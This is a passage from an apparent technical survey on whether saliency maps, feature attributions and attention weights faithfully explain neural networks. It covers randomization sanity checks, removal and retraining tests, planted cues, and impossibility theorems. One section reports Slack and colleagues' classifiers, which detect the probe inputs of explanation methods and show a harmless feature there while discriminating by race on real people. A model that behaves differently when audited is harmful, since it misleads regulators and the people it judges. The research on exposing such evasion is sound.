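In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a test that needs no ground truth. A network's parameters hold everything it has learned, so if a saliency map explains what the network learned, replacing the parameters with random numbers should change the map.

They ran the tests mainly on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. They randomized its weights in 17 stages, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down until no learned weights remained. At each stage they recomputed every saliency map for the same image and compared it with the original map. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

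They measured similarity in four ways. The first two used Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels by score and compares the rankings; 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. One used the signed scores and the other used absolute values, which treat −0.6 and 0.6 alike. The third measure, SSIM, compares local patterns of brightness, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. To check the scale, they compared gradient maps with random static, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

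The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the randomization proceeded, so Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the team randomized. The team also tried Guided Backpropagation on a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The maps from the trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

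The bird in the test photograph was still recognisable in the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps after several stages of randomization. The correlation between the original and randomized maps also stayed high when computed on absolute values. With signs included, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Anyone looking at the maps in the usual single-colour display would have missed the change.

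Whether Grad-CAM passed also depended on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM curve was at the top of the plot, with the curves of the two methods that failed.

The second test randomized the training data by shuffling the labels of the MNIST and Fashion MNIST images. The team trained networks on the shuffled labels until they were more than 95% accurate on the training images. These networks could only memorize the labels, and they did no better than guessing on new images. Their saliency maps should therefore differ from those of networks trained on the true labels.

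The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The Guided Backpropagation map changed, but its scores stayed positive over most of the digit. In the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps, many signs flipped but the shape of the digit remained clear. An analyst who saw only these maps could easily have thought they explained a network that could read digits.

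### Why an untrained network still gives a sensible map

Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. The tool uses no model or training data, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the maps. The most similar maps came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, the methods whose maps changed least under randomization. People recognise objects by their outlines, so a map of an object's outlines looks like a reasonable account of how a network recognised it.

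For saliency methods that multiply by the input, the outline comes from the image. For example, in a row of five pixels, (0, 0, 1, 1, 0), the object is the pair of ones. Multiplying the row by gradients from a hypothetical trained network, or by random gradients, gives zero everywhere outside the object.

| | Gradients | Gradient times input | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.3, −0.7, 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0.9, 0.4, 0 | 0, 0, 0.9, 0.4, 0 |
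| Random | −0.5, 0.8, −0.6, 0.7, −0.1 | 0, 0, −0.6, 0.7, 0 | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0 |

The object is in the same place in both maps because a pixel with value zero gives zero whatever its gradient. The rank correlation between the absolute values is 0.875. With signs it is −0.25, and if each random gradient is equally likely to be positive or negative, the signed correlation averages zero. Integrated gradients showed this pattern on Inception v3. The multiplication can also hide something that matters. In the random row, the second pixel has the largest gradient but vanishes from the map. Smilkov and colleagues had pointed out that if black is coded as 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

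Multiplication cannot be the whole explanation, because the plain gradient can trace edges as well. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network with one convolutional layer, a single 3 × 3 filter w, and a score that adds up everything the ReLUs let through:

S(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w∗x)ᵢⱼ),

where (w∗x)ᵢⱼ is the filter's output at position (i, j). Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if that output is positive and 0 if it is negative. A pixel affects only the nine outputs around it, and only through those that are switched on, so its gradient is

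∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1.

The gradient depends only on which of the nine outputs are on; the pixel's brightness does not appear in this formula. Across a uniform area, the outputs are usually all on or all off, so every pixel there has the same gradient. At an edge, some outputs may switch, which changes the gradient.

A single row of pixels is enough to see it. Let the filter's output at each pixel be 2 times the pixel, plus 3 times its left neighbour, minus 4 times its right neighbour. Run it over a long dim stretch of brightness 1 followed by a long bright stretch of brightness 2. These are the six pixels around the boundary:

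| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter output | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| On (1) or off (0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | −2 | −4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Everywhere else the gradient is 1. The map is flat across both stretches and jumps at the boundary, although nobody trained the filter. Some other filters would produce no edge. One with only positive weights, for example, would stay on throughout. But a layer has many filters, and random ones will often switch on or off at a boundary. Adebayo and colleagues suggested only tentatively that the same principle holds for networks with many layers. It cannot be equally strong for every method, since the plain gradient changed when they randomized Inception v3's weights.

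In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) had already found a more specific cause for Guided Backpropagation's behaviour. They analysed a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer, all with random weights. For each patch of the image, the backward pass adds up the filters that switched on, each multiplied by its weight in the output layer. A random filter switches on when it resembles the patch more than the patch's negative, so the average of the filters that switched on looks like the patch.

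In the ordinary gradient, the output weights are negative as often as positive, so the resemblance to the patch cancels out and leaves noise. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative weights, so nothing cancels and the sum rebuilds the patch. Nie and colleagues proved that, with enough filters, the map approximates the input image itself, whichever class it is supposed to explain. For filters covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, on the order of a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1.

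Their experiments supported this. In a random three-layer network with 256 filters, Guided Backpropagation reproduced a photograph of a tabby cat, while the plain gradient produced only noise. Small filters were essential, since a network without them couldn't match the image quality of one with 64 filters, even with 70,000 hidden units. In a trained network, the method recovered only part of the image because the trained filters suppressed much of the background, which makes the map look more like an explanation. This suppression happened in the convolutional layers. Training the later layers, which combine features into class scores, made almost no difference.

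A map made this way should hardly depend on the class, and Nie and colleagues tested that too. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between them. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for Guided Backpropagation. They also altered a picture of a panda, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same, even though it was now supposed to explain a different classification.

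### Replies to the tests

Critics accepted that an explanation should depend on the model, but they objected to how the tests measured that dependence and to the conclusions people drew from the scores.

One problem was the use of absolute values. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that Sundararajan and Taly showed in 2018 that integrated gradients passes the parameter test when the signs are kept. The same is true of the five-pixel row. The method therefore does not ignore the parameters, but the display that many people look at still discards the signs.

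Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task had confounded the results. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network's map may highlight the digit, and so may a perfect explanation of a trained network. The two maps would then match even though the method is not at fault. Many ImageNet photographs also have a single centred object.

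They therefore built tasks in which a correct map would not simply show everything in the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. In a third, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. On each task, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both gave maps that clearly differed from a random network's. For the paired photographs, the trained network's map covered only the espresso, while the random network's covered both pictures.

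These results refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation always ignores the model. They fit the analysis by Nie and colleagues, in which trained convolutional filters control which patches get through. But Yona and Greenfeld compared example maps by eye, on tasks designed to have an obvious answer. The results offer little help to someone using the method on an ordinary photograph classifier, where the trained and untrained maps look alike. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that if both methods pass a careful version of the test, the test may be too weak to help anyone choose between them.

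Binder and colleagues objected to using the similarity scores to rank methods. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) ÷ (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated static have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor tiny. Static therefore gets a nearly perfect score, since a lower similarity after randomization counts as better. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so some of the plain gradient's success may come from its speckle. When the team instead blurred the regions that each map scored highest and watched the output fall, Guided Backpropagation did better than the gradient.

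They also argued that randomizing from the top down leaves much of the network's behaviour intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. If the untouched lower layers give the same output whatever the surface of a lake looks like, no upper layers, trained or random, can respond to the lake, and every faithful map will leave it dark. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to stay influential. By their theorem, if one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group with the same number of activations, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to a randomized unit is at most about 3%. When they randomized one layer of a network with skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it unchanged, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the originals, so it was reasonable for the explanation to stay similar.

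This is a strong objection to drawing strong conclusions from the early stages of the cascade. It is weaker at the last stage, where no trained layer is left and Guided Backpropagation's maps still looked the same. Binder and colleagues still recommended the test, but only as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization affects the map.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomization test) averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, so that speckle improves a method's score less, and it randomizes the layers from the bottom up. The gradient-based methods then scored worse, while Guided Backpropagation was barely affected. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50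 to 0.46 on another.

Efficient MPRT drops similarity altogether. It randomizes the whole network at once and calculates

(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) ÷ ξ(e),

where e is the original map, ê is the map after randomization and ξ measures how evenly the map's values spread over a histogram. A random network should give a less orderly map, so a larger increase is better. If ξ rises from 2 to 3, the result is 0.5. By this measure Guided Backpropagation moved above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the order that Adebayo and colleagues had reported.

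The reversal is weak evidence in favour of Guided Backpropagation, because the new measure relies on a histogram, which records how many pixels have each value but not where they are. If the bright spot moved from the opacity to the tag without changing shape, the score would be zero. Hedström and colleagues also found that the measure did not always rank random static last. In some settings, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below it, though by small margins.

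They also evaluated the tests themselves by checking whether each gave stable results under small disturbances and different results under large ones, with 1 as a perfect score. The efficient version scored between 0.55 and 0.74, usually above the original's 0.52 to 0.69, but not every difference was statistically significant. The explanations from all ten methods changed to some degree under randomization, so every method passed on a pass-or-fail basis. However, none came close to the amount of change that would indicate perfect faithfulness, and no method was best in every comparison.

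Researchers have kept using both the old and the new versions of the test. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) used Efficient MPRT on methods for classifying aerial and satellite scenes. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) used the original rank correlations but randomized layers from both ends of the network, and found that in either direction its maps lost their structure once the first layer was randomized.

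### Vision transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and repeatedly pass information between them. These models lack some of the structure that produces the edge effect, so the earlier results may not apply to them.

Two studies from 2025 ran the top-down cascade on transformers. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomized a small standard model in steps, and its proposed maps broke down. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) tested a model redesigned to be easier to interpret, with a score that is a sum of contributions from separate patches. The correlation between the maps before and after randomization fell below 0.5 and then levelled off. The redesigned model was less accurate, reaching 75.0% on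 ImageNet against 81.1% for a comparable standard model. Each study tested its own new method, and Binder and colleagues' objections to top-down randomization apply to both.

A broader comparison suggests that a method can fail completely on some architectures. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, ran 14 methods on 10 architectures and found that no earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformer. Grad-CAM needs a final layer of feature maps laid out like the image. On EfficientViT, which lacks such a layer, Grad-CAM's brightest pixel landed on the object less often than a randomly placed point would.

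Nishankar and colleagues describe a less visible failure in methods that divide the output score among the pixels so that the shares add up to it. On several newer transformers, the shares instead added up to zero or to several times the score. The maps still highlighted the object and did well on tests of whether they pointed at it. Such tests can be very easy to pass. On datasets of large, centred objects, a blur in the middle of the frame, the same for every image, pointed at the object almost perfectly and beat most real methods on another common measure.

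### What a pass or a fail means

If a method gives the same map of an image for a trained network and for one with every parameter randomized, the map is not evidence of anything the network learned, because it would be the same if the network had learned nothing. The map could still happen to be correct, as with a lone digit on a black background. Yona and Greenfeld showed that a failed test applies to a particular network and task. The failure counts only if the comparison keeps the signs of the map's values and randomizes all the layers. When those conditions are met, the map is unsuitable for debugging the network or checking what it relies on.

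Passing the tests is much weaker evidence about a method than failing them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the parameter and label tests necessary but not sufficient, and it is easy to build a useless method that passes them. For example, a program could seed a random number generator with the network's parameters and output static. Any change to the parameters would change the static completely, so the program would outscore nearly every real method when measured by SSIM.

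A subtler case is a method that highlights the opacity for any trained pneumonia classifier and produces static for a random network. It passes the randomization test because its output depends on whether the network has been trained. But it gives the same map for classifier A, which relies mostly on the tag, as for classifier B, which relies mostly on the opacity. The radiologist needs to tell A from B, and the test doesn't check for this because it only compares a trained network with a random one.

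## Testing saliency maps by removing inputs and planting cues

Telling classifier A from classifier B requires changing the image and seeing how the score changes. A removal test applies this approach to any saliency map. The experimenter deletes the parts of an input that the map scores highest and measures how much the output changes. If the map is faithful, this should change the output more than deleting the same amount of any other part of the input.

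### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two such measures for text, and both also work for images. Let m(x) be the score that a model gives its predicted class for the full input x, and let r be the part that the explanation highlights. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r),

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the score drops when the highlighted part is gone. Despite the name, it has low sufficiency, because the highlighted part alone should nearly reproduce the score. For an X-ray with both features, classifier A scores 1.0, which gives these results:

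| Highlighted part | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Tag | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The map that highlights the tag does better on both measures, but the measures don't always agree. If either feature alone were enough for a full score, both maps would get 0 on both measures, which is bad for comprehensiveness but good for sufficiency. If the classifier needed both features, all four values would be 1, which is good for comprehensiveness but bad for sufficiency.

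A heat map scores every token or pixel, so the experimenter also has to choose how much to delete. DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the changes. On a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, comprehensiveness was 0.081 for random rankings, 0.180 for gradients and 0.437 for LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum that approximates those outputs. For text, it makes the copies by removing or masking words, so a test that also removes words may favour LIME.

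On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the sufficiency of LIME's rankings was −0.154, which means that the model was, on average, more confident when it had only some of the passage's words than when it had them all.

### Damaged inputs

Models are trained on whole passages and photographs, so an X-ray with a grey rectangle in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. If a grey patch lowered a classifier's score by 0.5 wherever it was placed, a map that highlighted empty background would get a comprehensiveness of 0.5.

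Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

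### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR (remove and retrain). For each explanation method, they computed a saliency map for every training and test image and replaced the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. They then trained five networks from scratch on the altered training images and measured their accuracy on the altered test images. A better method should cause a larger drop in accuracy.

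They first tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and removed features in the order of a ranking that put the useless ones first. Without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

Hooker and colleagues compared the methods with random rankings and an edge detector, neither of which uses the network, on three large image collections. Removing the pixels chosen by the plain gradient, integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels. SmoothGrad did no better than random. Two of its variants did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. The researchers could not explain why, but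 they noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects.

The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is not the one the map was supposed to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR mostly indicates how well a method identifies the key features of the dataset. Suppose the tag and the opacity always appear together. If an experimenter deletes the tag and retrains, the new network can learn to use the opacity and be just as accurate, so the tag looks unimportant even though it supplied nine tenths of A's score.

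Hooker and colleagues acknowledged both problems. They argued that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the deleted pixels were informative to the original network. For redundant features, they suggested deleting more and more of the input and watching for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last of those features is removed. That doesn't help with the X-ray, because the drop is the same whether the tag is ranked first and the opacity second or the other way round.

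A map's ROAR score also depends on the shape of the area it highlights. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, presented at a 2026 workshop, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of erasing half of each image in a set of bird photographs. Erasing random pixels left a retrained network 70.99% accurate, while erasing one randomly placed rectangle left it only 28.15% accurate, probably because scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels but a rectangle can cover the whole bird. The rectangle would therefore score far higher on ROAR, even though neither method uses any information about a network.

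Blurring a saliency map causes pixels to be removed in larger patches, but it cannot add information about the network, because the blur uses only the map. When Song and colleagues blurred maps on three datasets, the ROAR score still improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Under ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such distortions, the score improved in 78 of 81, although some of the differences were small. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) similarly reports that smoothing a new method's maps brought its ROAR result level with Grad-CAM's. The shape of the removed regions may also partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since they removed whole objects.

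Song and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which each image has two random pixels and the correct label is always the value of the first. A procedure that discards the map and always ranks the first pixel highest produces a ranking with no information about the original network. It still gets the best possible ROAR score, because a network retrained without that pixel can do no better than chance.

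### Hiding a model's reliance on race

Unnatural inputs can also mislead an explanation method directly. LIME and a related method, SHAP, explain a model's prediction using its outputs on altered copies of the input. SHAP replaces random subsets of features with typical values. It then weights the results by rules from game theory, so that the features' scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction for that input and its average prediction.

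Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this. The altered copies differ enough from real people's records that software can learn to recognise them. The team built classifiers that judged realistic records only by race or gender but switched to a harmless feature when a record looked artificial.

They tested these classifiers on data about criminal defendants, crime rates in American communities and German loan applicants. LIME ranked the harmless feature first for every test record in the first two datasets and for 91% in the third. The classifiers still made exactly the original discriminatory decisions on the real test records. The bias was harder to hide in SHAP's explanations. With one harmless feature, the sensitive attribute was no longer ranked first for 84% to 100% of records, but these classifiers matched the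 original decisions only 75% to 91% of the time. With two harmless features, the sensitive attribute dropped from first place for only about 70% of records.

LIME's explanations described reasonably well how these classifiers treated the altered copies, but misdescribed how they treated people. Slack and colleagues created this mismatch deliberately, so their results don't show how often it happens by accident. The results do show that a regulator can't rely on a harmless-looking explanation from a developer who has a reason to hide how a classifier behaves.

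### Planting a cue

The tests so far lack a correct answer to compare with the map. Researchers can create one by planting a cue in the training data and confirming that the trained model uses it. They can then check whether the map highlights the cue.

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They combined each of ten kinds of object with each of ten kinds of scene to make 100,000 images, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about chance level, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. A faithful map should therefore give the object a much higher score for the object network than for the scene network.

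Of the saliency methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference. Guided Backpropagation tended to give similar maps regardless of how much the object mattered. Yang and Kim also measured how often a map for the scene network gave the object a lower score than the background it covered. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on this measure.

In a further test, they adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog so that adding it to an image left a network's outputs almost unchanged. In over 80% of images, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still gave the dog much higher scores than the background it replaced. This result is less conclusive because parts of the dog could push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, and a faithful map would then highlight those parts.

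In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues inserted invented tokens into movie reviews and Wikipedia comments. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In the second, that token determined the label only if another special token also appeared. In the third, the label depended on the order of two tokens. Models trained on a mixture of real and altered text were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts containing these shortcuts. Models trained only on the original text were 50% accurate, so the labels could be predicted only from the invented tokens.

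The team then measured precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut. They tested two models: an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence, and BERT, a transformer from Google. Both represent a token as a list of numbers, so the gradient for each token is also a list, and the experimenter must reduce it to one score. For the list (3, −3), the mean is 0 but the length (the square root of the summed squares) is about 4.2. These are the ranges of precision over nine combinations of dataset and shortcut:

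| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, by length | 0.37–1.00 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient, by mean | 0.20–0.60 | 0.34–0.46 |
| Gradient times input | 0.35–1.00 | 0.29–0.59 |

For BERT, the same method could be excellent or poor depending on whether it used the length or the mean. Results on one model or shortcut also didn't carry over to another. On the LSTM, gradient times input was perfect for single-token shortcuts on all three datasets, but its precision fell to 0.35 on long movie reviews when the shortcut needed a second token. Bastings and colleagues planted only simple word patterns, so a method that finds these may still miss subtler shortcuts.

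### Cues that nobody is looking for

The researchers in these experiments knew what to look for, but a hospital that buys an X-ray classifier usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of training images. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images from other classes and checked that the network reclassified more than 85% of them as the cue's class. A normal network had to reclassify fewer than 10%.

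They first compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, using SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the randomization tests. On hand X-rays, maps from networks that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81, with Guided Backpropagation highest. So the maps did highlight a visible cue when the image contained one. All the methods performed poorly on the blur.

However, the maps of normal networks also resembled the ideal map. For dog photographs, integrated gradients scored 0.79 when the network relied on the tag and 0.77 when it did not. The plain gradient scored higher for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). For the dogs, then, a map's resemblance to the ideal one was almost no evidence that the network relied on the tag. SSIM compares entire maps, so some of this similarity may come from the empty background rather than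 the tag. The gap was wider on hand X-rays, where integrated gradients scored 0.67 when the network relied on the tag and 0.46 when it did not.

Someone who doesn't know about the tag may only examine images without it. For such images, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from normal networks with maps from networks that relied on the tag. On hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39, which they call weak, for the other methods. The maps differed, but a hospital with only one network has no normal network to compare it with, and nothing in the map would point to a tag that isn't in the image.

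They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how strongly they would recommend using a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). When the classifier relied on a planted cue and participants had no warning, the median was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Telling participants about possible cues did not change the SmoothGrad median. Informed participants rejected the classifier, with a median of 2, only when they saw explanations from TCAV, a method that measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names in advance.

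*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown cues. It proposes a measure for comparing how well all types of explanation method do this.

### A limit on what the scores can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies to every method with two properties, whereas the failures above might be faults of particular methods. The first property, completeness, is that the features' scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline. Completeness in this sense doesn't mean that the explanation mentions every factor. The second, linearity, is that if a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated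 gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The theorem concerns questions about changing a feature within some range around its actual value, such as whether a higher income would help a loan applicant. It requires the baseline to include values outside that range. It also requires that the model could be any of a fairly rich set, including functions made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks can easily represent. Suppose a user looks at the scores and decides whether raising a feature raises the output or lowers it. Let specificity be the chance of being right about the hardest model of the first kind, and sensitivity the same for the second kind. Then

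specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

A model with one feature, brightness, illustrates the reason. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual value 1.

| Brightness | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model P | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Output of model Q | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.9 |

Any complete method gives brightness a score of 1 for both models, because each model's output is 0 at the baseline brightness and 1 at the actual brightness. But increasing the brightness slightly from there raises P's output and lowers Q's. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the set combines that behaviour with that score.

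The theorem shows that a positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and that a score of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature, though people commonly read the scores this way. But the theorem doesn't cover the change from the baseline to the actual value, which the score of 1 describes correctly for both P and Q. Someone who asks what would happen if the tag were missing may be asking about that larger change.

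The guarantee fails because of the worst models in the set, and the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but were no better than guessing on images.

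*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows theoretically that methods satisfying the standard requirements tend to give similar scores, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that either is right. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. The proof starts from the fact that equally good models can rely on different features. Classifiers A and B are such a pair when the tag and the opacity always appear together, and a ranking that puts the same feature first for both is wrong about one of them.

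Some questions still have reliable answers. If the model is linear, all the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues tested recover its behaviour exactly, and the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input of any smooth model. For larger changes, they recommend choosing a precise question and answering it by running the model on many altered inputs. For example, a user might ask whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the user knows a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this isn't practical for a whole image.

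## Attention weights as explanations

A saliency method runs a separate calculation on a trained model. Many text models already compute something that looks like a saliency map, because they give every token an attention weight while producing an output. Researchers displayed these weights as heat maps over text for several years before testing whether the heat maps were faithful.

### How attention works

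Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, added attention to a translation network. Earlier networks of this kind encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers), and their translations got much worse as sentences grew longer. The new network kept a separate vector hᵢ for each source word and combined these vectors anew before writing each word of the translation.

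To make the mixture, a small network gives each source position i a score eᵢ for how well it matches the word about to be written. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) ÷ Σₖ exp(eₖ).

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. The network multiplies each vector by its weight and adds up the results:

c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ.

The layers that produce the next word take c as input, not the separate vectors. A text classifier computes c once for the whole text. Suppose it gives the words "what a waste" the scores 1, 0 and 2. Their exponentials are about 2.7, 1 and 7.4, so the weights are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67.

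On a heat map of these weights, "waste" would be the brightest word, and most readers would agree that it makes the phrase negative. The explanation seems to come with the model, which already computes one weight per token and multiplies each vector by its weight. Nobody has to choose or run an extra method.

The patterns in translation also looked right. When the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it gave "Area" the most weight for "zone", then moved back one English word at a time. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that such alignments "agree well with our intuition". Attention also raised translation scores from 17.82 to 26.75 on BLEU, a standard 0-to-100 measure of similarity to human translations.

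### Different weights, same output

In most of the models in this debate, however, an encoder reads the whole text and produces the vectors hᵢ before the attention layer weights them. Bahdanau and colleagues noted that each vector holds information about the entire sentence, with a focus on the words near position i. A weight of 0.67 at the position of "waste" therefore applies to a summary of the text centred on "waste", not to the word itself.

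Neighbouring summaries can be very similar. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (2.0, 1.0) and (2.1, 1.0), and the classifier's score is the sum of the two numbers in c.

| Weights | c | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | (2.01, 1.00) | 3.01 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | (2.09, 1.00) | 3.09 |

The two heat maps highlight different words, but the score hardly changes. This can happen even when the tokens' vectors aren't similar. If three tokens have the one-number vectors 1, 2 and 3, then weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give c = 2.

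### Replacing the weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights faithfully explain the outputs of trained models. They reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that very different weights should produce a different output. Most of their ten datasets involved sorting texts into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews or hospital discharge summaries with and without a diagnosis of diabetes. The rest involved question answering or natural language inference, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

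Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions and carries information from word to word. For comparison, they also trained models with a simpler encoder in which each token's vector depends only on that token.

"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which record how much the output changes when one word is deleted. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%. For a BiLSTM encoder, the average τ on each task was between 0.08 and 0.47 for gradients and between 0.05 and 0.44 for leave-one-out scores. For a simple encoder, the averages for gradients were between 0.48 and 0.84.

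Long texts contain many irrelevant words, which two methods may rank differently by chance, and this could lower τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but argued that such noise should affect every comparison. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other considerably more than either agreed with attention, except in the inference task.

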